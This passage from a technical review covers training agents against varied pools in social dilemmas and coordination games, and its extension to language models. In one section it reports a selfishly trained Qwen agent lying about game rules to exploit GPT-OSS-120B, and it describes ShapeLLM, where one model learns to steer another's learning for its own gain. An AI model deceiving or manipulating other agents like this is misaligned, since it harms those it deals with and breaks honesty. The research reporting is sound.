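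A2C takes little compute because the student runs its network only once per move, but it depends on tuning and can be unstable between extorters. The best learning rate and reward scaling each varied tenfold across Weis and colleagues' four experiments, so a new game will probably need its own search for these settings.

### Predictive Policy Improvement

PPI also uses only the student's own records. After the 200,000 pretraining games, the program alternates between playing and retraining for 30 phases of 20,000 games each.

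1. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each observation, reward and action in a player's record, including that player's own next move.
2. Before each real move, the student uses the network as a simulator. For each of its two options it plays out the next 15 rounds, with the network supplying both players' later moves and the rewards. The average total is the option's estimated value, *Q*.
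3. The student multiplies the network's predicted probability for each option by exp(*βQ*), with *β* = 0.01, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then picks its move from these probabilities.
4. Between phases, the program resets the network to random weights and trains it on all the games collected so far, including the pretraining games.

Each reweighting changes the policy only slightly. If cooperating has an estimated value 5 points higher than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of exp(0.05), or about 1.05, which moves a student from cooperating 50% of the time to about 51%. If the gap stayed at 5 and the network learned each new policy exactly, the student would cooperate 82% of the time after 30 phases. With a gap of 15, the difference between 15 rounds of mutual cooperation and 15 of mutual defection, it would cooperate 99% of the time.

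The steps are small because the values are reliable only near the current policy. *Q* estimates the reward if the student makes one different move and then goes back to playing as the network predicts. Weis and colleagues derive the reweighting rule by maximising this estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from the network's predictions. A smaller *β* means a larger penalty.

The network's training data also change slowly. By the last phase, the newest 20,000 games make up less than 3% of the data, so a network that predicted average behaviour would lag far behind the student's current policy. The network used here reads the whole game, so it may recognise a late-phase student from its early moves and adjust its predictions, but Weis and colleagues did not measure this.

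The description of PPI is inconsistent in a way that matters for anyone reproducing it. In the text, the reweighted policy plays the games, but in the pseudocode the plain network does. The text must be right, because without reweighting nothing would favour moves that earn more reward.

PPI needs far more computation than A2C. The 30 phases contain 600,000 games, or 60 million moves, and simulating 15 rounds even once for each of two options at every move would take 1.8 billion simulated rounds. The 15-round limit also means that a student trained with PPI ignores any benefit that comes later, whereas A2C still gives a reward 50 rounds away about 60% of its full weight. However, PPI can learn from recorded games between other players, which A2C as used here cannot do.

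### What PPI's equilibrium theorems prove

PPI training is circular because the network determines how the student plays, the student's play produces new data, and the data determine the next network. Weis and colleagues compare this to traffic forecasts, which change the traffic they predict when drivers act on them. They define a predictive equilibrium as a point where every agent's network is the best available predictor of the games the agents produce together.

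They could not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists for ordinary neural networks, so they proved two weaker results. The first is that at least one local equilibrium exists if the possible weights form a bounded region without gaps or dents and the training gradient changes smoothly with the weights. At a local equilibrium, no small change to a network would improve its predictions of the current data. The second result is that, under similar conditions, there is an equilibrium in which agents choose their networks at random from a fixed distribution.

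The proofs show that a resting point exists, but not that training will reach it or that the students will cooperate there. Two students that always defect are at a resting point if their networks give cooperation a probability of zero. Reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, so the students keep defecting and the predictions stay correct.

By the same reasoning, even worse outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose one student always cooperates, the other always defects, and both networks predict this with certainty. The cooperator loses 1 point every round, but its network has no data on what would happen if it defected, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't require its guess to be correct. Real networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the cooperator would occasionally defect, find that this earns more points, and gradually move away from the equilibrium. An equilibrium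 can therefore exist without being stable. The evidence that PPI leads to cooperation comes from the experiments, not these theorems.

Another theorem shows that if the networks' predictions are perfect, PPI's equilibrium is consistent with a "subjective embedded equilibrium", a concept from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). In such an equilibrium, each agent plays its best response according to its own beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes, as with the exploited cooperator.

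The framework describes idealised agents that see themselves as part of the world, and so predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will make the same choice, so it will get a payoff of 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. Under standard game theory, both players should defect, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

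The framework's main convergence result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent must start by giving some probability to the way the world, including the other agents, really works. This is hard to satisfy when agents model each other. If one agent adds another's strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change, which would leave the other agent's list incomplete. The 2025 paper solves this for ideal agents that consider every computable world. PPI is a practical approximation that uses a small recurrent network, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

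PPI students predict their own moves, so they may cooperate for a different reason from the one Weis and colleagues give. In games between students, both players behave alike, so the network might learn that a player who cooperates usually has a cooperative opponent. Its simulations would then favour cooperation even if the student's move had no influence on the other player. The experiments suggest that this isn't the main cause, because A2C students also cooperated, although A2C doesn't predict its own moves in this way, and PPI students without static opponents defected even though they did predict their own moves.

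### Which algorithm to use

A2C is the sensible starting point for a mixed pool with static opponents, since it needs no information about the other agents and little computation. PPI is worth the extra effort if recorded games are available or A2C proves unstable. COALA-PG suits opponents that learn between games, provided the designer controls the training and knows when each opponent updates. Researchers who train language models use other algorithms, including Advantage Alignment and GRPO.

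The evidence for the simpler algorithms is narrower than for COALA-PG. Weis and colleagues conclude that learning-aware methods are unnecessary for cooperation, but they tested A2C and PPI only in the prisoner's dilemma. Using these algorithms in a game like CleanUp-lite would also require a new set of static opponents. Choosing five probabilities at random for each opponent produces a reasonable range of opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that moved at random around a grid would rarely reward or punish anyone.

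| Method | What training must know about the other agent | What it computes | Where it failed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its weights or a fitted model of them, its payoffs and its learning rule | The effect of the agent's weights on the opponent's next update | Chicken between two LOLA agents; extortion with a long look-ahead | Small games in which agents can see each other's weights |
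| M-FOS | Its strategy in simple games, otherwise records of past games | A new way of playing after each game | Defection in mixed groups of sequence models | Finding out how far a learning rule can be exploited |
| Shaper | Records of games before and after its updates | Scores of many random weight changes | Scored below a memoryless method in the Coin Game | Long games against naive learners |
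| COALA-PG | Whether it is a naive learner, and when it updates | A policy gradient corrected for batches | Defection without naive learners in the group | Opponents that learn between games |
| A2C | Nothing beyond the student's own record | How much better each move turned out than predicted | Defection without static opponents; relapse in some isolated pairs | First choice for a mixed pool |
| PPI | Nothing beyond the student's own record | Predictions of whole games and 15-round simulations | Defection without static opponents and with random pretraining | When recorded games and ample computing power are available |

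## Learning a partner's conventions when rewards are shared

A varied pool can also train students for teams whose members all receive the same reward. The student must then find out which convention its partner follows, just as two people walking toward each other in a corridor must both keep left or both keep right.

The procedure is nearly the same. A program first trains many separate pairs of agents in self-play, so that different pairs settle on different conventions. It then freezes the agents' weights and puts the agents in a pool. The student trains with unlabelled partners from this pool to find a best response to the pool as a whole, meaning the policy with the highest average team score.

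Ad hoc teamwork is the general problem of building an agent that can work with teammates it has never met, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a varied population as a dominant method. A closely related term, zero-shot coordination, means coordinating with a new partner without further training. The student may still adapt within an episode, because this doesn't change its weights.

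*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a small signalling game to show what a student has to infer. In each of 16 rounds, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks a letter from A to D. The other player, the student, sees the letter and either guesses the number or passes. The team gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and scores 0 for a pass. The number is revealed at the end of each round.

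Pairs trained separately invent different codes, and there are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers. If all 24 are equally likely, a student that always assumes the same code guesses right a quarter of the time and averages −8 points. A student that passes when it sees an unfamiliar letter scores 13 in almost every game. It needs to see only three pairings, since the fourth follows.

### Why extortion plays no part

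Players with a shared reward cannot compete for a larger share of the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the factor-3 extorter averages 9/7 a round against a victim that always cooperates, and the victim averages 3/7. If both players instead received the sum, each would get 12/7, or about 1.71, compared with 2 under steady cooperation. Withholding cooperation would therefore reduce the extorter's reward by the same amount as its partner's.

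A student may still gain by influencing its partner, for instance by drawing it towards a better convention, but both then gain equally. The student doesn't need to learn reciprocity from the pool, as it would in a social dilemma, so every partner in the pool can be frozen.

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the definition of ad hoc teamwork allows each agent to have its own reward, although the vast majority of existing work gives all teammates the same one.

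### Making partners differ

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a varied pool of agents for their method, Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents in self-play from different random starting weights and saved each one at the start of training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. The different starting weights produced different conventions, and the saved versions added different levels of skill.

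They tested the method in Overcooked, a game that most of the later work also uses. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they fill a pot with ingredients, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. When the student's partner was an agent trained to imitate people, the pair made 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 when the student's pool had contained only fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, people scored higher with a Fictitious Co-Play student than with any other agent tested.

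Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward variety directly. While the pool is in training, an agent that takes action *a* receives a bonus of

−*α* log *π̄*(*a*),

where *π̄*(*a*) is the average probability of that action across the population and *α* sets the size of the bonus. An action that every agent always takes earns nothing extra, while a rare one earns a lot. On average the bonus is proportional to the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's average policy.

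This measure doesn't distinguish different conventions from randomness. If one agent always steps left and another always steps right, their average policy is half left and half right. Two agents that each choose left or right with equal probability have the same average policy and get the same bonus, but neither follows a convention that a student could learn. The team reward discourages useless randomness, but not always enough. One of the agents that Zhao and colleagues describe still threw an onion into a random spot.

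They also had the student train more often with difficult partners, because a student can raise its average score by concentrating on easy ones. Under the simplest version of this rule, a student with three partners would meet the one it does worst with in half of its episodes, the next in a third and the easiest in a sixth. *PopGen* (2026) uses the same scheme with partners written as executable code, which take little compute to run during training.

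Both of these pools contain only agents that pursue the official score, but real partners may want something else. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an example from a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every agent in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup. When the student met a partner collecting tomatoes, it added onions to the same pot and produced a worthless mixture.

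Random reward shaping fixes this by giving each partner private rewards or penalties of random size for events such as picking up a plate. A partner that loses points for handling onions will learn to make tomato soup. The idea goes back to *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which used random rewards to find varied strategies in games of trust and then trained an adaptive agent against them. Yu and colleagues proved that for any partner with a fixed way of playing, some private reward can account for its behavior, but the proof doesn't cover partners that adapt to the student.

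### Teammates of graded skill

Fictitious Co-Play mixes skilled and unskilled partners at random. In *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023) asked which level of partner skill helps a beginner most, and whether the order of partners matters. They trained a pair of agents in Overcooked for 10,000 episodes and saved one of them after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes. Each saved version was the frozen teammate of a new "student", which learned from scratch on the team's reward.

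The least skilled teammate led to the highest team reward, but the student made almost no deliveries. Bhati and colleagues call such a student a "lazy agent". With the medium-skilled teammate, team reward was nearly as high by the end of training, and the student delivered the most.

"Lazy" may be the wrong word for these students, because their individual scores record who delivers the soup, and a student could have been fetching onions instead. The team's reward also rose during training although the teammate was frozen, so the student must have learned something useful, even if only to keep out of the way. A shared reward doesn't distinguish between these cases because it is the same whoever does the work.

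In another experiment, the student's teammate changed after each third of training. Going from the most skilled teammate to the least skilled gave a higher final reward than the reverse order. But that order ended with the least skilled teammate, which had produced the best team scores anyway, while the reverse order ended with the most skilled. The final rewards therefore depended on both what each student had learned and which teammate it had at the end. Testing both students with the same held-out partners would separate the two effects. Training with a single medium-skilled teammate did better than either order, but the study used only one kitchen and five random seeds.

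### A student that leads as well as follows

The partners in all of these pools were frozen and mostly kept to their own habits, so the student learned to adapt to whatever its partner did. This misses an opportunity if the partner could also have followed a better convention.

Suppose an episode has 10 rounds and there are two conventions. The reward for a round is 1.0 if both players follow the better convention, 0.6 if both follow the worse one, and 0 if they follow different ones. Half of the partners know both conventions and will match the student immediately. The other half know only the worse one.

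| Student's approach | Partner knows both | Partner knows only the worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worse convention | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always the better convention | 10.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Better convention first, then adapt | 10.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

The test lowers the reward by 0.6 with a partner that can't follow and raises it by 4.0 with one that can. It therefore raises the average reward as long as more than about 13% of partners know both conventions.

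Real partners may take longer to respond. If a flexible partner switches only after *k* rounds of mismatch, the student has to hold out for *k* rounds with everyone, and its average falls to 0.8(10 − *k*). This is more than 6.0 if *k* is 1 or 2, but less if *k* is 3. In an episode of 20 rounds, holding out for up to four rounds would be worthwhile.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, build a pool that teaches a student to make this test. It has three levels:

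1. The base agents learn in self-play, and each follows one convention.
2. Each follower trains with base agents from only some of the conventions. It learns to adapt among those and can't follow the rest.
3. The student trains with both the base agents and the followers.

The new element is that each follower can adopt only some conventions. If every follower could adopt all of them, the student could insist on the best one. Because followers differ in which conventions they can adopt, the student has to find out which ones its current partner can manage.

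To build the followers, the program must first group the base agents by convention. It has every pair of base agents play together, then groups agents that score well with the same partners and badly with the same partners. The researchers set the number of groups by hand. The grouping also lets the program draw every convention equally often, even if self-play rarely discovers some of them. In a separate test where some conventions were much harder to discover, drawing them equally often raised the score by up to 40% when partners were spread evenly across the conventions.

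Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a repeated matrix game, two players each choose one of eight actions for 20 rounds and score when their choices match. In a rendezvous task, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and each can see how the other is moving but not where it is. In Task-Relay, they pass an object back and forth and apply tools to it, and they can finish in five ways. Only one player can hold the object at a time and changing tools takes time, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works.

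The baselines included Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy populations and SyKLRBR, a method that trains agents in levels but doesn't limit their repertoires. The table gives results for the version of each task in which every convention has a different value. Each score is a percentage of the highest score possible with the same partner, averaged over five seeds. The baseline column shows the best score from any earlier method in that row.

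| Task | Partners | Best baseline | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Fixed convention | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| Matrix game | Trained followers | 64.2 | 81.1 |
| Matrix game | Hand-written followers | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Rendezvous | Fixed convention | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Rendezvous | Trained followers | 74.8 | 91.3 |
| Rendezvous | Hand-written followers | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed convention | 60.7 | 62.9 |
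| Task-Relay | Trained followers | 18.2 | 67.4 |
| Task-Relay | Hand-written followers | 28.5 | 68.1 |

The trained followers were produced the same way as those in the student's own pool, so the hand-written ones are the harder test. ConventionPlay still did much better with the hand-written followers in two of the three tasks. In the matrix game the gain was small, probably because each hand-written partner there has only one other action to switch to, and switches only if the student happens to play it. With eight actions, finding the right one can take much of the episode.

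The gain was largest in Task-Relay, where students trained with the earlier methods often reached a deadlock with an adaptive partner because each waited for the other to commit to a way of building the object. When all conventions were worth the same, the student had nothing to gain by leading its partner to a different one, and ConventionPlay had no consistent advantage.

Sriraman and colleagues report that testing fixed partners lowers the score by 0–5%. They measure scores as a share of the most points the game allows, and on that scale ConventionPlay earned 36.6% in the matrix game and Fictitious Co-Play 37.4%. When scores are measured as a share of what each partner could achieve, as in the table, the gap is about nine percentage points. This is probably because the student tests longest when its partner knows only a low-value convention, so the few points it loses are a large share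 of what it could have earned with that partner. With a partner committed to the worst convention, the ConventionPlay student took 3 to 6 rounds to adopt that convention, while students trained with most of the other methods took 1 to 3.

If the players' interests partly conflict, the same skill could become a problem. A student that has learned to lead would lead its partner to the convention that gives the student the highest reward, which would bring back the pressure towards unequal terms.

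### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues see another weakness in training one student with the whole pool. Adapting is hard to learn, and a student can often get a decent average reward from one compromise policy that hardly responds to its partner. In their signalling game, a single student fell further behind as the number of codes in the pool grew.

Their alternative is to train several specialists and choose between them during play. They first measure how alike two pairs of agents are by exchanging their members:

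similarity = (total score of the two exchanged pairs) / (total score of the two original pairs).

If the original pairs score 100 each and the exchanged pairs score 20 and 40, the similarity is 60/200, or 0.3, and the two original pairs probably follow different conventions. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to sort the pool into groups, and the program trains a specialist for each group.

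The program must still recognise which group a new partner resembles. Ni and colleagues call their solution theory of mind, a psychologists' term for reasoning about what others intend. They train one network per group to predict a partner's next goal, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, and a general network to do the same for partners from all groups. At each step of play, the program chooses the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's, and that group's specialist takes the next action.

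They tested this in seven Overcooked kitchens with 10 agents for training and 10 held-out partners, all made with random reward shaping. The method matched or beat a single student in six of the seven kitchens when players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest kitchen, they also varied the pool size from 5 to 75 agents. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more, which suggests that the single student did not make full use of the pool's variety.

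In a social dilemma, splitting a student into specialists would carry a risk that doesn't exist when rewards are shared. A specialist trained only for games with other students might defect, as Weis and colleagues' labelled students did.

The method assumes that the partner resembles some group in the pool. The agent also learns only to follow the partner's convention, because no specialist trains with partners that could be led to a better one.

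### Learning from several episodes with one partner

A single episode may not be enough to understand a partner, so *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) lets the student use the last five episodes. Its Coordination Transformer is a sequence model of the kind used for language, and it learns by imitation instead of trial and error.

To make the training data, they used random reward shaping to create 36 partners for each kitchen, then trained a separate best-response agent for each partner. The transformer reads a record of one of these agents playing with its partner, plus a new situation from the game, and learns to predict what the agent would do in that situation. Each best-response agent has trained with only one partner, so it needs no evidence about its partner, but the transformer has to work out the right response from the record.

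At test time, the agent starts with an empty record and adds each episode when it ends. Wang and colleagues paired the agent with 10 held-out partners in most kitchens and 15 in one, for 50 episodes each. The table shows average team scores, with each soup worth 20 points.

| Kitchen | Best other method | Coordination Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41.3 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 30.2 | 46.0 |
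| Counter Circuit | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 101.9 |
| Average of all five | 56.3 | 68.8 |

The transformer's clearest gains came in the kitchen with several recipes and in Counter Circuit, where a good response depends heavily on the partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks can work almost independently, so they have less to learn about each other. On average, though, the transformer earned only 57% of what a best response to each partner would earn, compared with 44% for the strongest alternative. In a football game with two unfamiliar teammates, it scored 2.5 goals per episode, while the next best method, plain imitation without the earlier episodes, scored 2.0.

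Part of the advantage may come from having more information, because several of the other methods remember only the current episode. But two methods that also used earlier episodes did worse on average than an ordinary student trained on the same sort of pool. Both compressed the record into a short summary, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lost important information.

The transformer kept improving over roughly its first 15 episodes with a new partner. When the researchers switched partners without warning, it took one to six episodes to recover. Its scores fell when its record covered more than five episodes, probably because the older episodes no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

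Thirty-six people also played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, where the transformer had no advantage with artificial partners. Teams with the transformer averaged 63.5, compared with 53.0 for teams with the next best agent, and half of the participants named the transformer the best partner. People adapt too, and may have made better use of a partner that responded to them.

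A drawback of imitation here is that the transformer's training contains no examples of the deliberate probing that ConventionPlay students learn. The agents it copies already suit their partners, so they never need to test them.

### Teams with more than one student

A student that works well when all its teammates are unfamiliar may not work well when one of them is a copy of itself. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a three-player game. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player picks 1. Each unfamiliar player picks 1 with probability one third.

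With two such teammates, a single student wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does. If it picks 1, both of the others must pick 0, and if it picks 0, exactly one of them must pick 1. Each has probability 4/9. If two copies of the student play with one stranger and both use the same probability of picking 1, the best they can do is still 4/9. But if one copy always picks 1 and the other always picks 0, the team wins whenever the stranger picks 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Training a student alone gives it no reason to learn this division of roles.

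Students that have learned to lead can have similar trouble. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Sriraman and colleagues also paired ConventionPlay students with each other. In the matrix game with conventions of different value, these pairs achieved only 60% of the possible score, the lowest of the four methods tested, while pairs trained with SyKLRBR achieved 92%. In the rendezvous task with landmarks of different value, ConventionPlay pairs did best but reached only 65%. The students had trained with partners that kept to one convention and partners that followed, but never with another leader. Adding other students to the pool, as Weis and colleagues did for the prisoner's dilemma, would let them practice with other leaders.

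## Applying the method to language models

Weis and colleagues argue that training against a varied pool should carry over to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. These models already learn in context and have trained on a wide range of tasks and behaviours. The students in the experiment were much simpler. They were small recurrent networks that took moves and rewards as input, with no language involved.

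In an interview with VentureBeat, a technology news site, Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the paper, recommended that developers use a "mixed pool" training routine and said they could reproduce the same dynamics with standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO. The article suggests varying the pool through system prompts (standing instructions to a model), fine-tuned weights or underlying policies. It also describes the trained agent as a language model, but the agent trained in the paper was not one.

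Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to early December 2026 found no experiment that trained language models against a mixed pool of agents. Several experiments cover parts of the mechanism, though, and some give reasons for caution.

### How GRPO works

Like A2C, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes a model's choices more likely when they earn more reward than expected. It omits A2C's critic because critics have often been unstable or ineffective in language models. Instead, the model attempts the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

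This gets expensive in a repeated game. Every round creates a new prompt containing all the earlier rounds, and each prompt would need its own group of attempts. Piche and colleagues avoid the problem by playing *K* complete games from the same random seed, so that chance events such as the value of the items are the same in all of them. The credit for a move in game *k* is

*A*ₖ = *G*ₖ − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *G*ₘ,

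where *G*ₖ is the discounted reward from that round to the end of the game, and the sum runs over the other games in the group. Suppose four games earn 10, 12, 14 and 24 points from some round onwards. The move in the last game gets a credit of 24 − 12 = 12, while the move in the first gets 10 − 16.7 = −6.7. The program applies this credit to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that round.

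GRPO requires only the student's own record, so in principle it could replace A2C in a mixed pool, but all the games in a group should then be against the same opponent. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, a student that always defects earns 1.8 a round against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, and 0.2 against one that cooperates 10% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the choice of opponent alone makes a difference of 160 points. If both opponents were in one group, GRPO would reward the student for being matched with the more cooperative one.

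*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a language model against a frozen copy of itself in a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. The model played 20 matches in each role, and the program then made 300 updates. The trained model gained about 27 points a match against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, but lost 10 to 12 points a match to GPT-5.4. The game was zero-sum, so the players had no reason to cooperate, but the run suggests that practice against copies of one model may not prepare an agent for stronger opponents.

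### What selfish training does to language models

Piche and colleagues used GRPO for the selfish training described at the start, which led open models to play greedily in all three games. The models had 4 to 8 billion weights, which stayed fixed while the researchers trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each model. Each game had ten rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially scored above the mutual-defection payoff, then gradually fell to it. In a second game, Split No-Comm, two players claim shares of hats, books and balls that they value differently. The trained agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those worth little to them.

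The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players exchange one message each before they claim coins from a pool of ten. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, for an average of 27.5 points. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other can take all ten for 100 points, and the average is 50. Since the hands change every round, both players would score more over time if the one with the losing hand always claimed nothing. The trained agents were honest about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

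### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then changed the update rule. Advantage Alignment, an algorithm first developed for small networks, adds a term to the credit for each move. With *A*¹ and *A*² for the two agents' advantages (how much better a move turned out for each than expected), agent 1's credit in round *t* is

*A*¹ₜ + *βγA*²ₜ Σ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ,

where the sum covers the earlier rounds *k*, *γ* discounts older ones, and *β* sets the strength of the new term.

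The sum measures how well the game has been going for agent 1. Suppose a generous move lowers agent 1's score by one point and raises agent 2's by three. With the prisoner's dilemma settings, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, a sum of +2 gives the move a credit of −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes it more likely. If the sum is −2, the credit is −3.7, and training makes the move less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when it has been doing well.

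This differs from the varied-pool method in two ways. The update rule itself favours reciprocity, whereas students in a mixed pool have to develop it from their own rewards. The training program also needs the other agent's advantages, so training requires access to both agents' rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need this information.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, was trained with Advantage Alignment and averaged 2.96 points a round against itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. In Split No-Comm, it reached about 86% of the highest possible joint score. The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Selfish" agents were trained on their own score, and "shared-reward" agents on the sum of both scores.

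| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared-reward | Shared-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared-reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Shared-reward agents scored highest when playing together but did badly against selfish agents. Advantage Alignment agents had a lower joint score but lost far less to selfish agents. They also took slightly more than their share from partners that always cooperated.

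The method isn't reliable yet. In each of the two games about dividing items, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues trained another open model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs failed and produced malformed text.

### A pool of past selves

One part of this experiment comes close to a varied pool. On average, the student played half of its games against earlier versions of itself, stored in a buffer, and the rest against its current self. To test what the buffer does, Piche and colleagues removed either the buffer or the Advantage Alignment term.

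| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, every run ended in greedy play, even with the buffer. With the term, runs in Split No-Comm ended in cooperation when the buffer was used and in greedy play when it wasn't. Playing a variety of opponents seems to have stabilised cooperation but not to have produced it on its own.

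This is the closest to a negative result for the varied-pool method in language models, but it's weak evidence. A buffer of past selves contains only earlier versions of the model, and if none of them consistently punished defection, adding more gave the student no reason to cooperate. Ten rounds also leave a student little time to benefit from what it learns about an opponent. By contrast, Weis and colleagues kept static opponents in the pool throughout, including some that strongly rewarded cooperation.

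### Training against a frozen language model

Piche and colleagues also trained selfish agents against a single frozen opponent. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim and gave up the coins. In a single run, an agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned to exploit it after about 150 steps.

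When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. Ordinary training is therefore enough to teach a language model to cooperate with an opponent that reciprocates strongly. This matches the incentive that turns extortion into cooperation in small networks.

The exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B fits the proposed mechanism less closely, in which giving in to an extorter is the victim's best response. GPT-OSS-120B gave in because it treated a false statement as true, and the experiment doesn't show that giving in was its best option.

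### ShapeLLM

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can steer how another learns. They used PPO to train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to language models by putting the memory of earlier games in the prompt.

A trial consists of five games in a row, each 20 rounds long. The naive learner sees only the previous round and updates its weights after every game. The other agent, the shaper, also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial. It updates its weights only when the trial ends, so it can learn which behaviour scores well once the naive learner has changed. The table gives average points per round after training.

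| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The researchers repeated this with learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, and the shaper earned at least 3.95 against each of them. Giving one agent the running count without the slower updates did not produce the same effect.

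The learner's 0.10 is well below the 1 point it could have earned by always defecting, a harsher result than extortion. The learner had probably almost stopped trying defection by then, so its updates contained little evidence that defecting would earn more. M-FOS took advantage of naive learners in a similar way.

The last two rows of the table show shaping that helped both players. In the stag hunt, two naive learners settled on hunting hare, the safe but worse outcome, in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its partner to hunt stag. The shaper needed no change to its reward because it also earns most when both hunt stag.

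To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to raise the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until mutual cooperation was its best outcome. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this led to the shaper cooperating while the learner defected, which is the usual weakness of a summed reward.

So a language model can learn to influence another model's weight updates for its own benefit. In Weis and colleagues' account, students influence adaptation *within* a game, but the naive learner here could adapt little within a game because it saw only one past round. The main experiments paired each shaper with a naive learner. The next step in Weis and colleagues' account would be to train two shapers against each other with their rewards unchanged.

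### Whether existing models adapt to their opponents

A language model might already be able to adapt in context, which a small network has to learn from scratch. If so, training against a mixed pool would only need to preserve that ability and direct it at the game.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed strategies. The prompt never named the game. It showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round, though every game lasted 30 rounds.

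The model adapted well to an opponent that always cooperates. Its average probability of defecting, the best response, rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the last ten, when it also identified the opponent correctly almost every time.

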